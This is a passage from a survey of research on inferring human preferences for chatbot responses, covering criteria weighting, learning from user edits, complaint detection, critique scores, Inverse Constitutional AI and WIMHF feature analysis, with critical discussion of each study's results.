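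Academic reviewers, by contrast, gave each criterion more weight when the other scores were high. Kitch and Shah analyzed 75,859 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. An extra point on one criterion raised the overall rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, by about 0.4 when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. A single weight for soundness would average these effects together. Contribution accounted for 47% of the three criteria's power to predict the overall rating, but this doesn't show that contribution caused the ratings.

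The method can also compare LLM judges with people. On ICLR 2024 papers, GPT-4o's overall ratings followed from its criteria scores much more consistently than human reviewers' did, with an unexplained error of 0.32 against 1.25. Part of this gap is expected, because the human figure pools thousands of people who may weigh the criteria differently. Consistency alone wouldn't make GPT-4o a good stand-in for people, because a judge can apply the wrong rule consistently. But the rule linking GPT-4o's criteria scores to its overall ratings was also closer to the human one than Llama 3.1 70B's was.

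Two conditions limit the use of this method for chatbot feedback. Evaluators have to score each criterion, which ordinary users rarely do, and a higher score on a criterion must never count against a response. "How well did the length suit you?" meets the second condition, but a word count doesn't. The criteria scores may also be less independent than they seem. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports that crowdworkers' scores varied less from one criterion to another when they scored several criteria together than when they scored each separately. If an overall impression shapes the criteria scores, a formula that predicts the overall rating from them has cause and effect partly backwards.

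### Learning a description from edits

People who use an AI system to draft text often correct it before they send it, even when no one has asked them for feedback. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) propose PRELUDE, a framework that infers a plain-language description of a user's preference from these corrections. They assume that a hidden preference, which may depend on the kind of document, drives all of the user's edits. They aim to reduce the total edit cost, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user has to insert, delete or replace.

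Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, goes through the same steps for each document:

1. It turns the document into a vector and finds the most similar past documents, either one or five of them.
2. An LLM combines the preference descriptions stored with those documents into one. For the first document there is nothing to combine.
3. The LLM writes a draft, with the combined description in its prompt.
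4. The user edits the draft, or leaves it alone.
5. If she changed more than a set amount, the LLM writes a new description that explains her edits. If she changed less, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used.
6. CIPHER stores the description with the document's vector for future use.

Step 5 has a rule for small edits because an LLM prompted to explain an almost unedited draft would describe the user as having no preferences. CIPHER never retrains the LLM, and users could read and correct the description of their preferences.

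Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summarizing documents and on writing emails from notes, with 200 documents for each task. GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a tweet-like style with emojis for abstracts of scientific papers. CIPHER never received the document's type. GPT-4 first checked whether each draft satisfied the preference and edited only those that didn't, because it changed every draft when the researchers asked it to edit directly.

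The table gives each method's total edit cost, averaged over three runs. CIPHER and the method that shows past edits both used five similar documents.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt, with no description | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
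| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

With CIPHER, the simulated user changed about 165 tokens per summary instead of 241, and about 50 per email instead of 156. Using one description for everything made the summaries worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits a Wikipedia page is wrong for a children's news story. CIPHER's early descriptions sometimes mixed styles too. After 19 documents, its description for Wikipedia pages correctly included bullet points but also "a Narrative Q&A Style", although question-and-answer format was the preference for film reviews. That phrase no longer appeared by document 124.

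A low edit cost doesn't prove that the inferred description is right. Gao and colleagues checked how often the description was closer to the true preference for that type of document than to the preference for any other type. This happened 48% of the time for summaries and 47% for emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. A version of CIPHER with a different way of comparing documents had an even lower edit cost for emails, 8,391, but its descriptions matched only 36% of the time. Edit costs varied a lot between runs, so this version's lower cost could be due to chance. A wrong description could also help, because two of the four email preferences called for an informal tone and the other two for a professional one, so a description from the wrong type of email could still get the tone right.

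The evidence from real people is thin, and none of them edited drafts to suit their own taste. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries. In 73.3% of the pairs, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that showed past edits. Three people edited summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those GPT-4 wrote with that preference in the prompt.

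Real users' edits would probably be harder to learn from. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, the edits and the descriptions in the main experiment, so its own edits may have been unusually easy for it to explain. Real users also edit for reasons other than style. If a user made few edits to a mediocre draft to save time, CIPHER would treat that as a sign that its description was right.

### Complaints in conversation

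Many chatbot users neither score nor edit a response, but they may object to it in their next message. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to find messages in real conversations that repeated or rephrased a request, pointed out a fault with or without a correction, asked for clarification, or praised the response. They excluded the praise and used a second model to keep only the messages that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which were 47.9% of the remainder. If someone asked for a pasta recipe and then added that it should be vegan, this filter would remove the second message. The filter makes sense for correcting general faults, but the messages it removes may be more useful for inferring what a particular user values.

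Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps models fix faulty responses. They took answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant errors in them in four ways, for example by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. This produced 2,000 faulty responses, each with a simulated complaint. A large model and a small model each revised every response, once with the complaint and once without, and an LLM judged whether the revision had fixed the fault. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 examples from real conversations.

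| Source of the fault | Model revising the response | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B (small) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case, and it helped the small model most. But another LLM judge often missed the improvement when it compared the revisions made with and without feedback and couldn't see the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault. For real complaints, the judge preferred that revision 54% of the time when the small model wrote it and 34% of the time when the large model did. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Still, the results suggest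 that a developer who replaces users with an LLM judge could lose the information that made the users' complaints useful.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. When people checked the LLM's verdicts on whether a fault had been fixed, their agreement with the LLM was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real complaints are harder to check partly because a user who writes "that's wrong" doesn't say what would be right.

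Even accurate detection would give an incomplete picture of what users value. A satisfied user has little reason to say so, and one who gives up may simply leave, so silence can mean either. Messages that contain feedback are often ambiguous. A user who rephrases her question may have received a wrong answer, noticed that her question was unclear, or just wanted another version. People who complain are also unlikely to be typical. They may be more patient than those who leave, or know enough about the subject to spot a mistake. Counting complaints shows which faults prompt people to write, but not how many users a fault affects or how much it lowers their opinion of a response. To estimate those, a developer would need ratings from a random sample of users, including those who gave no feedback.

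### Turning a critique into a score

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, propose turning written feedback back into a number. A person or an LLM writes a short critique saying what a response lacks. A language model converts the response and the critique into vectors, S₁ and S₂, and the score is their cosine similarity:

score = (S₁ · S₂) / (‖S₁‖ ‖S₂‖).

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the critic finds nothing missing, the response automatically gets 1. The idea is that a critique about content missing from the response will have a vector further from the response's vector.

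However, a critique can be similar to an answer because they share a subject, whatever the critique says about quality. If an answer about the wine stain leaves out the warning about hot water, a critique that points this out would mention the stain, the shirt and the water. It would probably score as quite similar to the answer, even though the omission could ruin the shirt. A trivial suggestion to discuss the price of dry cleaning might score lower.

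One of Stranges and Yang's examples shows the problem. The prompt asked for a sea snake that can stay in fire. According to one response, the yellow-bellied sea snake, a real species, can survive brief exposure to fire thanks to its nervous system and skin secretions. The other response gave only a species name. The LLM critic's feedback on the first response was to add more detail about the secretions and the resistance to fire, which repeated much of the response's wording. After conversion to a 10-point scale, the first response scored 8.78 and the other 5.68. The snake's resistance to fire was made up, but Stranges and Yang attribute the first response's higher score to the details it shared with the feedback.

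The paper also reports that only 2% of pairs tied under its critique scores, compared with about 43% when the same LLM rated responses from 1 to 10. Fewer ties give a training algorithm more pairs to learn from, but random scores would rarely tie either, so a low tie rate doesn't show that the higher score goes to the response people prefer. The experiments don't test this, because an LLM wrote all the critiques and another LLM judged the results. A small model trained on the critique scores beat its original version in 52.0% of 1,000 comparisons, compared with 50.1% when trained on ordinary ratings and 49.9% when trained on random ones. None of these differences was statistically significant.

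To test this directly, researchers could ask people to critique two responses in writing and then choose between them. They could compare how often the critique-based scores and the same people's numerical ratings matched the choice. They could also replace each critique with one written about another response to the same prompt. If the scores still predicted choices equally well, they would be measuring something about the responses themselves, such as how much of the subject they covered, rather than what the evaluator found missing.

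## Turning choices into a list of written principles

Most preference datasets record only which response won, without critiques or edits. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, ICAI, that tries to explain such choices with a few sentences that anyone can read, such as "Select the response that is more concise". It is named after Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which developers write a list of principles (a "constitution") and a language model uses the list to judge responses. ICAI works in reverse, starting with the judgments and looking for principles that would produce them.

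### The problem and the algorithm

Findeis and colleagues define the problem as finding the list c that maximizes

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c.

Here p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices that an LLM judge M makes with the list in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The limit n keeps the list short enough to read. Because the judge is part of the formula, the best list for one judge may not be the best for another.

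No one can search every possible list, so the algorithm takes five steps:

1. **Propose.** An LLM reads one pair of responses and the human choice, and writes several principles that could explain it. It does this for each pair.
2. **Cluster.** A second model turns the principles into vectors, and a standard algorithm sorts similar ones into groups.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
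4. **Test.** An LLM applies each remaining principle to every pair, and answers that it favors the first response, favors the second or isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top n.

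*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that many proposed principles fit only the pair they came from, and that the random choice in step 3 can keep one of these over a better principle from the same group. The paper instead keeps the principle closest to the center of the group.

Clifford and colleagues define a principle's coverage as the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those pairs on which it favors the response people chose. Suppose a principle favoring numbered steps applies to 40 of 100 pairs and gets 28 right. Its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 70%. Another principle, favoring safety warnings, applies to 12 pairs and gets 11 right, for a coverage of 12% and an accuracy of 92%. Step 5 gives the first principle 28 − 12 = 16 points and the second 11 − 1 = 10, so numbered steps rank higher. This ranking makes sense for prediction,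 because someone who followed one principle and guessed on all other pairs would expect to get 58 right with the first and 55 with the second.

However, the algorithm scores each principle separately, whereas the formula scores the whole list. Two principles that both reward brevity could each score highly, even though the second would add little to the first.

### Known and reversed preferences

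Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on choices whose reasons they knew. They made three datasets of 30 pairs, each following three rules. One set had arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Another favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those choices. With the inferred lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 87% of the arbitrary choices, 92% of the conventional ones and 84% of the reversed ones. The algorithm had inferred the lists from these same pairs, so the test shows that it can recover simple rules but not that the lists predict new choices.

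Testing and filtering the principles was essential. When the researchers selected principles at random instead, agreement fell to 52% for the arbitrary choices and 31% for the reversed ones. Evidently, many of the reasons an LLM proposes for a choice are bad.

The researchers then used AlpacaEval, a public dataset of 648 pairs that four people each judged. They inferred lists of principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced the majority's choices about as well without a list as with one. When the researchers reversed every choice, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. A repeat with all 648 pairs gave 34% without a list and 61% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than guessing on the reversed choices, so a judge must also be able to follow principles that go against its training.

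The evidence for lists inferred for individuals and groups is weaker. Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users with contrasting tastes, who had made 9 and 12 choices, and inferred three principles for each. Each list helped GPT-4o reproduce the choices of the user it was inferred from, but worked less well for the other user. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, and with many candidate principles and only 9 choices, a few principles are likely to fit by luck.

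For PRISM, the researchers studied people born in one region who ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another who ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. The first group's lists emphasized concise answers, while the second group's often included a preference for more detail. But the researchers used only pairs in which the first group had chosen Mistral-7b over another model, so that group's lists may reflect how Mistral-7b's answers differ from other models' rather than how the group's tastes differ from other people's. Comparing the group with people from elsewhere who also chose Mistral-7b would help distinguish these explanations.

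### From principles to a decision

Even a good list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues show this gap by dividing the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles from the data. An annotator applies each principle to each pair and votes for A, B or neither. An executor uses the list or the votes to make a single choice. In ICAI, an LLM usually fills all three roles, and as executor it doesn't have to show how it weighed the principles.

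Take the two answers about the wine stain, and call the 150-word answer A and the 50-word answer B. Suppose that ICAI has produced this list:

| Select the response that… | Accuracy on past choices | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| warns about mistakes that could make things worse | 70% | A |
| is more concise | 60% | B |
| gets to the instructions sooner | 58% | B |

A majority vote picks B. A priority vote, which follows the applicable principle with the highest past accuracy, picks A. An LLM judge that reads the list could pick either, so the written principles alone don't determine the choice. Neither voting rule is clearly better. The majority vote may count brevity twice, because the second and third principles overlap, while the priority vote considers only the warning.

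Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, using six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they selected 30 principles using training data and tested several executors on held-out choices. The table gives the average reconstruction accuracy, including results for ICAI+, their improved method for finding principles.

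| Executor | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With ICAI's principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. The difference in their accuracy implies that the judge was right in about 57% of their disagreements, so its way of combining the principles was slightly better than counting votes. The highest achievable score is well below 100% because people's own judgments are inconsistent.

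Decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about the votes, are executors whose every step a reader can follow, but they are a poor way to count votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to exactly reproduce a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints. A tree small enough to read has to rely on a few principles and ignore the rest, much as a priority vote does.

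The majority vote's accuracy also fell more on new data, from 69.5% on the training choices to 60.7% on the held-out ones, while the LLM judge's fell from 66.4% to 64.5%. One reason is that Clifford and colleagues chose the 30 principles to make the majority vote as accurate as possible on the training data. Another is that many principles were extremely narrow, and a narrow principle can match one or two training choices perfectly without helping to predict new ones. In one AlpacaEval run, at least half of the 30 principles applied to no more than about 2 of the 520 training pairs. A PRISM list included "avoids mentioning previous recipe failures".

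### The same words in different models

Different models can also apply the same written principle differently. Clifford and colleagues had all six models apply the same 60 ICAI principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favored the same response 72.2% of the time on average. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but the detailed results attribute that figure to ICAI+.) When the same model applied the principles again, its judgments matched its earlier ones 80.5% of the time.

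So changing the model matters, but much of the disagreement occurs even when the model stays the same. Two different models disagreed on about 28% of these votes on average, and a single model disagreed with its own earlier answers on nearly 20%. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, lowered the average agreement between models. Pairs that included it agreed about 66% of the time, compared with 75% for the other pairs. A stronger annotator might reduce the disagreement, but a developer who publishes a list of principles should still name the model that applied it.

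The list of principles depends on which model discovers them. From the same PRISM data, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini produced ones about inviting further discussion and giving practical cash-flow advice. When each model judged held-out choices using its own list, DeepSeek v3.1 reproduced 65.7% of them and GPT-4o-mini 66.0%. The two lists give different pictures of PRISM's participants, and these accuracy figures are no reason to trust one more than the other.

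### Filtering and rewriting principles

ICAI+ revises or discards weak principles before they reach the list. The discoverer proposes principles as before, and the annotator applies each one to a sample of up to 100 training pairs. In most runs, the algorithm discards a principle after 50 pairs if the principle has applied to fewer than 2% of them. It also discards any principle with an accuracy below 55%, once there are enough votes to judge. If the accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer uses examples of the principle's correct and incorrect votes to rewrite it and correct the mistakes. The new version goes through the same test. This continues until 50 principles have passed.

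The rewritten principles are broader and often contain exceptions. On AlpacaEval, ICAI produced "includes more specific hashtags", while ICAI+ produced "precisely follows quantitative constraints, unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements". Across the 18 combinations, average coverage on held-out pairs rose from about 17% to 50%, and average accuracy from about 60% to 62%.

These improvements raised the LLM judge's reconstruction accuracy by only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. The majority vote's accuracy rose more, from 60.7% to 64.6%, and its agreement with the judge rose from 73.4% to 78.4%. A developer who uses ICAI+ can therefore count votes openly instead of relying on the judge and lose almost no accuracy. Models agreed with each other on 73.0% of votes, almost the same as before, and agreed slightly less often about whether a principle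 was relevant.

Better scores for individual principles don't guarantee a better list, because the principles may all improve on the same easy pairs. When Clifford and colleagues took the principles with the best individual scores, many were near-duplicates about accurate detail. When they instead chose principles that corrected one another's mistakes, the list was more varied but about as accurate on new choices. The varied list is more informative to read, but reconstruction accuracy doesn't measure that.

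### How much the judge contributes

Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of an LLM judge's accuracy comes from the judge rather than the list of principles. A judge can fill gaps in vague principles, ignore silly ones and settle conflicts by its own standards. In their results for GPT-5.4-nano on PRISM with ICAI's principles, a majority of the model's votes reproduced 59.0% of choices, while the same model acting as judge reproduced 69.3%. The difference may indicate how much the judge contributes.

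That gap could have another cause. The published prompt template for the judge includes the user's question, but the annotator's template has no separate place for it. If the annotator saw only the responses, the judge had more information as well as more freedom.

The experiments with AlpacaEval support the conclusion more directly, because GPT-4o did about as well with no list. In the larger test, it matched 34% of the reversed choices without a list, which implies that it would have matched about 66% of the original ones. In Clifford and colleagues' runs on the same dataset, GPT-4o scored 64.1% with a list from ICAI and 68.0% with one from ICAI+. The studies used different prompts and test pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that the lists helped. Clifford and colleagues' tables don't include a judge without a list, and adding one would be the simplest way to measure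 what the principles contribute.

The reversed choices are the best evidence that a list can carry information, since the list raised GPT-4o's agreement with them from 27% to 66%. But Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles can put a model into an "opposite persona", so that it reverses its usual judgments even on pairs that the principles don't cover. If so, the gain would have come mostly from this general reversal, and many different lists might have had the same effect.

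Replacing the judge with a majority vote makes the final step transparent, but an LLM still casts the votes. This matters for ICAI+ because applying its principles can come close to judging which response is better. One principle is to prefer the response with "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". To apply it, the annotator must decide what is correct and essential, and how much detail is too much. The annotator may now be making some of the judgments that ICAI left to the executor, which would help explain why the two executors agreed more often while the models didn't.

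A developer could check for this by comparing each list with a decoy, such as one inferred from randomly relabelled choices or from another dataset. Any accuracy that remains with the decoy can't come from the original list's information about these evaluators.

### What the lists are good for

Principle lists are more useful for suggesting what to investigate in a dataset than for explaining how anyone made a choice. Findeis and colleagues used ICAI this way to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, selected by hand the ones that seemed to describe undesirable habits, and had GPT-4o-mini apply those to about 13,000 pairs.

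The principle favoring a response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" had 57.7% accuracy on PRISM and 57.1% on Chatbot Arena, with about 97% coverage on both. This fits the positive weight on length that Chen and colleagues found in PRISM. The principle's wording is misleading, though, because PRISM's 50-word limit makes it implausible that 97% of its pairs contain an overly long response. GPT-4o-mini probably just picked the longer response. Checking a sample of the votes would help readers judge whether the principle describes them accurately.

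The same method can compare datasets. A principle favoring numbered lists was between 62% and 73% accurate on all three datasets, where it applied. A principle favoring neutrality over information was 58.0% accurate on PRISM but 40.8% accurate on Chatbot Arena, so the two groups of evaluators seem to have had opposite preferences. A developer who dislikes one of these preferences could edit the list of principles and use it to relabel the data. Pairs on which executors or annotators disagree are good candidates for human review.

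A harmful principle that predicts choices is worth investigating even if no evaluator consciously followed it, because a reward model trained on the same data might learn it. But a list with no harmful principles doesn't prove that the data is free of prejudice. A prejudice that affects 5% of pairs would fall below ICAI's usual 10% cutoff, however strongly it influenced those choices. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias in their lists, and attribute this partly to the small datasets and the focus on broad principles.

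### Better sources of candidate reasons

An LLM that sees only the choices can easily guess the wrong reasons for them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response said that it didn't speak "whatever language that is" and asked for English. The other named the two nonsense words and asked what they meant. The annotator preferred the second and wrote that the first seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that comment, an LLM might reasonably infer that the annotator preferred more detail.

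In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have several LLM personas debate each choice to widen the range of candidate reasons, then turn the competing arguments into principles for an LLM judge or a decision tree. On two benchmarks of creative tasks, this predicted preferences better on average than other methods based on principles or deliberation. The debate should reduce ICAI's tendency to settle on the first plausible explanation. In the flurk example, one persona might argue for detail and another for tone, and tests on other pairs could show which argument predicts more choices.

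However, the debate adds no new evidence about the evaluator, because the personas can only guess at her reasons. The decision tree does show explicitly how the principles are combined, which answers part of Clifford and colleagues' criticism, but it still depends on how a model interprets each principle. Kingslin and colleagues also report that LLM annotators preferred the resulting lists. This is weak evidence that the lists describe people, since LLMs may simply prefer the kind of reasons that LLMs write.

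Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features of the responses and then describe them in words, rather than asking an LLM for reasons. Bell and colleagues instead extract principles from the reasons that annotators wrote for their choices in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and add others from PRISM participants' survey answers about how AI should behave. People preferred the combined list to one from ICAI, both for themselves and for governing AI in general. The comparison doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed to this preference, because the survey also added principles about safety and fairness, which HelpSteer2 annotators mentioned much less often. It also didn't test which list better predicts people's choices.

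## Finding preferred features statistically

Researchers can find preferred features statistically by measuring how the two responses in each pair differ, then calculating which differences correlate with being chosen. They can decide beforehand which features to measure, or use an algorithm to find features in the data. Inverse Constitutional AI instead starts from a language model's guesses about why people made particular choices.

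### Features chosen in advance

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, drew up a list of 13 factors, including length, fluency, the number of facts and whether a response answers the question. Simple rules measure length, while GPT-4o or another trained model measures factors that need more judgment. Their framework, PROFILE, then gives each factor a score:

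factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T).

C is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the factor, D is the number in which it has less, and T is the number of ties. If people pick the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40, length scores 0.2.

Oh and colleagues found that when people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, their choices most closely followed whether a summary kept the post's intent (0.596) and its level of formality (0.594). Words that weren't in the post counted slightly against a summary (−0.167). The researchers also had LLMs write summaries that would deserve each score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o nearly always made the summaries meant for higher scores longer, so the figure for length was 0.978. Its ranking of the factors had a correlation of only 0.156 with people's, compared with 0.822 when it judged existing summaries.

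PROFILE scores each factor without holding the others fixed, so its scores aren't aspect weights.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, sort the reasons for preferring a response into five dimensions: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Each dimension has five options, which for style are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency. GPT-4o reads the prompt, both responses and which one was preferred, then picks the most likely option in every dimension, even if the responses differ only in style.

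Kim and colleagues use these labels to keep a model from drifting towards the most popular features when it trains repeatedly on its own responses. They assign features to new prompts in the same proportions as in the original data, then turn those features into instructions for the model. Models trained this way did better on standard benchmarks, but that doesn't show that GPT-4o had identified people's real reasons.

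A fixed list lets researchers compare groups of evaluators on the same features, but it can't reveal a preference for a feature that nobody thought to include. PROFILE's list, for example, has no entry for environmental advice, which has one of the largest effects on choices in the Community Alignment dataset.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

WIMHF, the method Movva and colleagues present in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, revealed that effect. They distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which its responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict people's choices. If both answers about the wine stain always included the warning about hot water, no number of votes could show whether people value the warning.

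Which preferences a dataset can measure depends only on how its responses differ, so a developer can check this before paying anyone to judge them. For example, PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values, but WIMHF found different kinds of variation in their responses. PRISM's responses differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with subjects such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's differed in content, such as whether a response recommended luxury or focused on community ties. Movva and colleagues think this is because PRISM's responses came from many models, whereas Community Alignment's came from one model instructed to vary its answers.

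### How WIMHF finds features

WIMHF analyzes each dataset separately, in five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. WIMHF subtracts response B's vector from response A's.
2. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this difference using 32 features, of which about four are active (not zero) for a typical pair. It learns the features by trying to rebuild the original difference from these few values. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
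3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times, with different examples.
4. GPT-5-mini applies each description to 300 other pairs on which the feature is active, and decides whether it fits A, B or neither. WIMHF keeps the description that best matches the feature's values, and drops the feature if the match could easily be chance.
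5. A regression estimates how each remaining feature relates to people's choices.

People's choices play no part until the last step, which fits this equation:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, z is the feature's value, and ℓ is how many more words A has than B. Both z and ℓ are measured in standard deviations. The coefficient β describes how the feature relates to choices among pairs with the same difference in length.

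Suppose β is 0.4. Raising z by one standard deviation then multiplies the odds of A winning by e^0.4, or about 1.49. (The paper mistakenly says that this multiplies the log-odds.) If A had a 50% chance of winning, its odds rise from 1 to 1.49 and its chance rises to about 60%. If A had an 80% chance, its odds rise from 4 to about 6 and its chance rises only to about 86%.

β comes closer to an aspect weight than PROFILE's score does, because it allows for length. But each feature has its own regression, so the other features can still vary. If refusals rarely contain lists, for example, some of an apparent dislike of refusals could be a liking for lists.

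Movva and colleagues mostly report a simpler figure, the change in win rate. This is the difference in A's predicted chance of winning between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does, with length held constant. On LMArena, the change for headings, lists and bold text is +19 percentage points. Because WIMHF shuffles the order of the responses, a formatted response therefore beats an equally long unformatted one nearly 60% of the time.

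The sparse autoencoder makes more of the features possible to name. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the check in step 4. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize vectors, only 4.9 of 32 passed.

### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets: HH-RLHF, PRISM, LMArena, Community Alignment, a set of Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and two other collections used for training (PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture). They removed questions with objectively correct answers because an embedding is unlikely to capture whether an answer is right.

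They compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices to find out how much the features miss. They measured prediction by AUC. Given a random pair that A won and a random pair that B won, AUC is the chance that a model gives A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The last column of the table shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's.

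| Dataset | WIMHF features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The paper's headline claim is that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's signal. This figure is the average of the percentages for five of the seven datasets. Dividing the features' average improvement by the reward model's gives 65%, so the choice of method hardly matters. The spread between datasets matters more. By reading WIMHF's list, a developer could learn most of what a reward model would pick up from LMArena, but less than a third of what it would pick up from HH-RLHF.

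The features also overlap with the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices, and WIMHF never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, an LLM checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it checked for four random inactive features instead.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The LLM's instructions were to ignore direction, so "does not discuss AI" would match a comment praising the discussion of AI. Active features also describe the responses the annotators read, and inactive ones mostly don't, so annotators who write about the responses will tend to mention active features whether or not those features influenced their choices. A better comparison would be with active features that don't predict choices.

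Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Forty-three of WIMHF's 50 features had a statistically significant relation to choices, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's. WIMHF's features tended to be more specific, and Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena users' preference for formatting and their dislike of refusals. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, each still contributed significant features, so a developer might want to use both methods.

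### The same feature, opposite preferences

These are some of the preferences that WIMHF found, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
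| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |

Refusing is the most strongly disliked feature on LMArena, the reverse of the result for HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues found that in the LMArena pairs with the highest values of this feature, most refusals were of toxic requests, and the other model often complied.

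These opposite results don't show that the two groups have different values, because the groups had different tasks. In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers looked for harm, while LMArena's visitors voted on answers to their own requests. The same person might mark a violent story as harmful when paid to look for harm, but vote for it on LMArena after asking for a violent story.

Because each dataset has its own features, Movva and colleagues also chose twelve general descriptions and had an LLM apply them to 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone did well on LMArena but was the most disliked of the twelve in PRISM.

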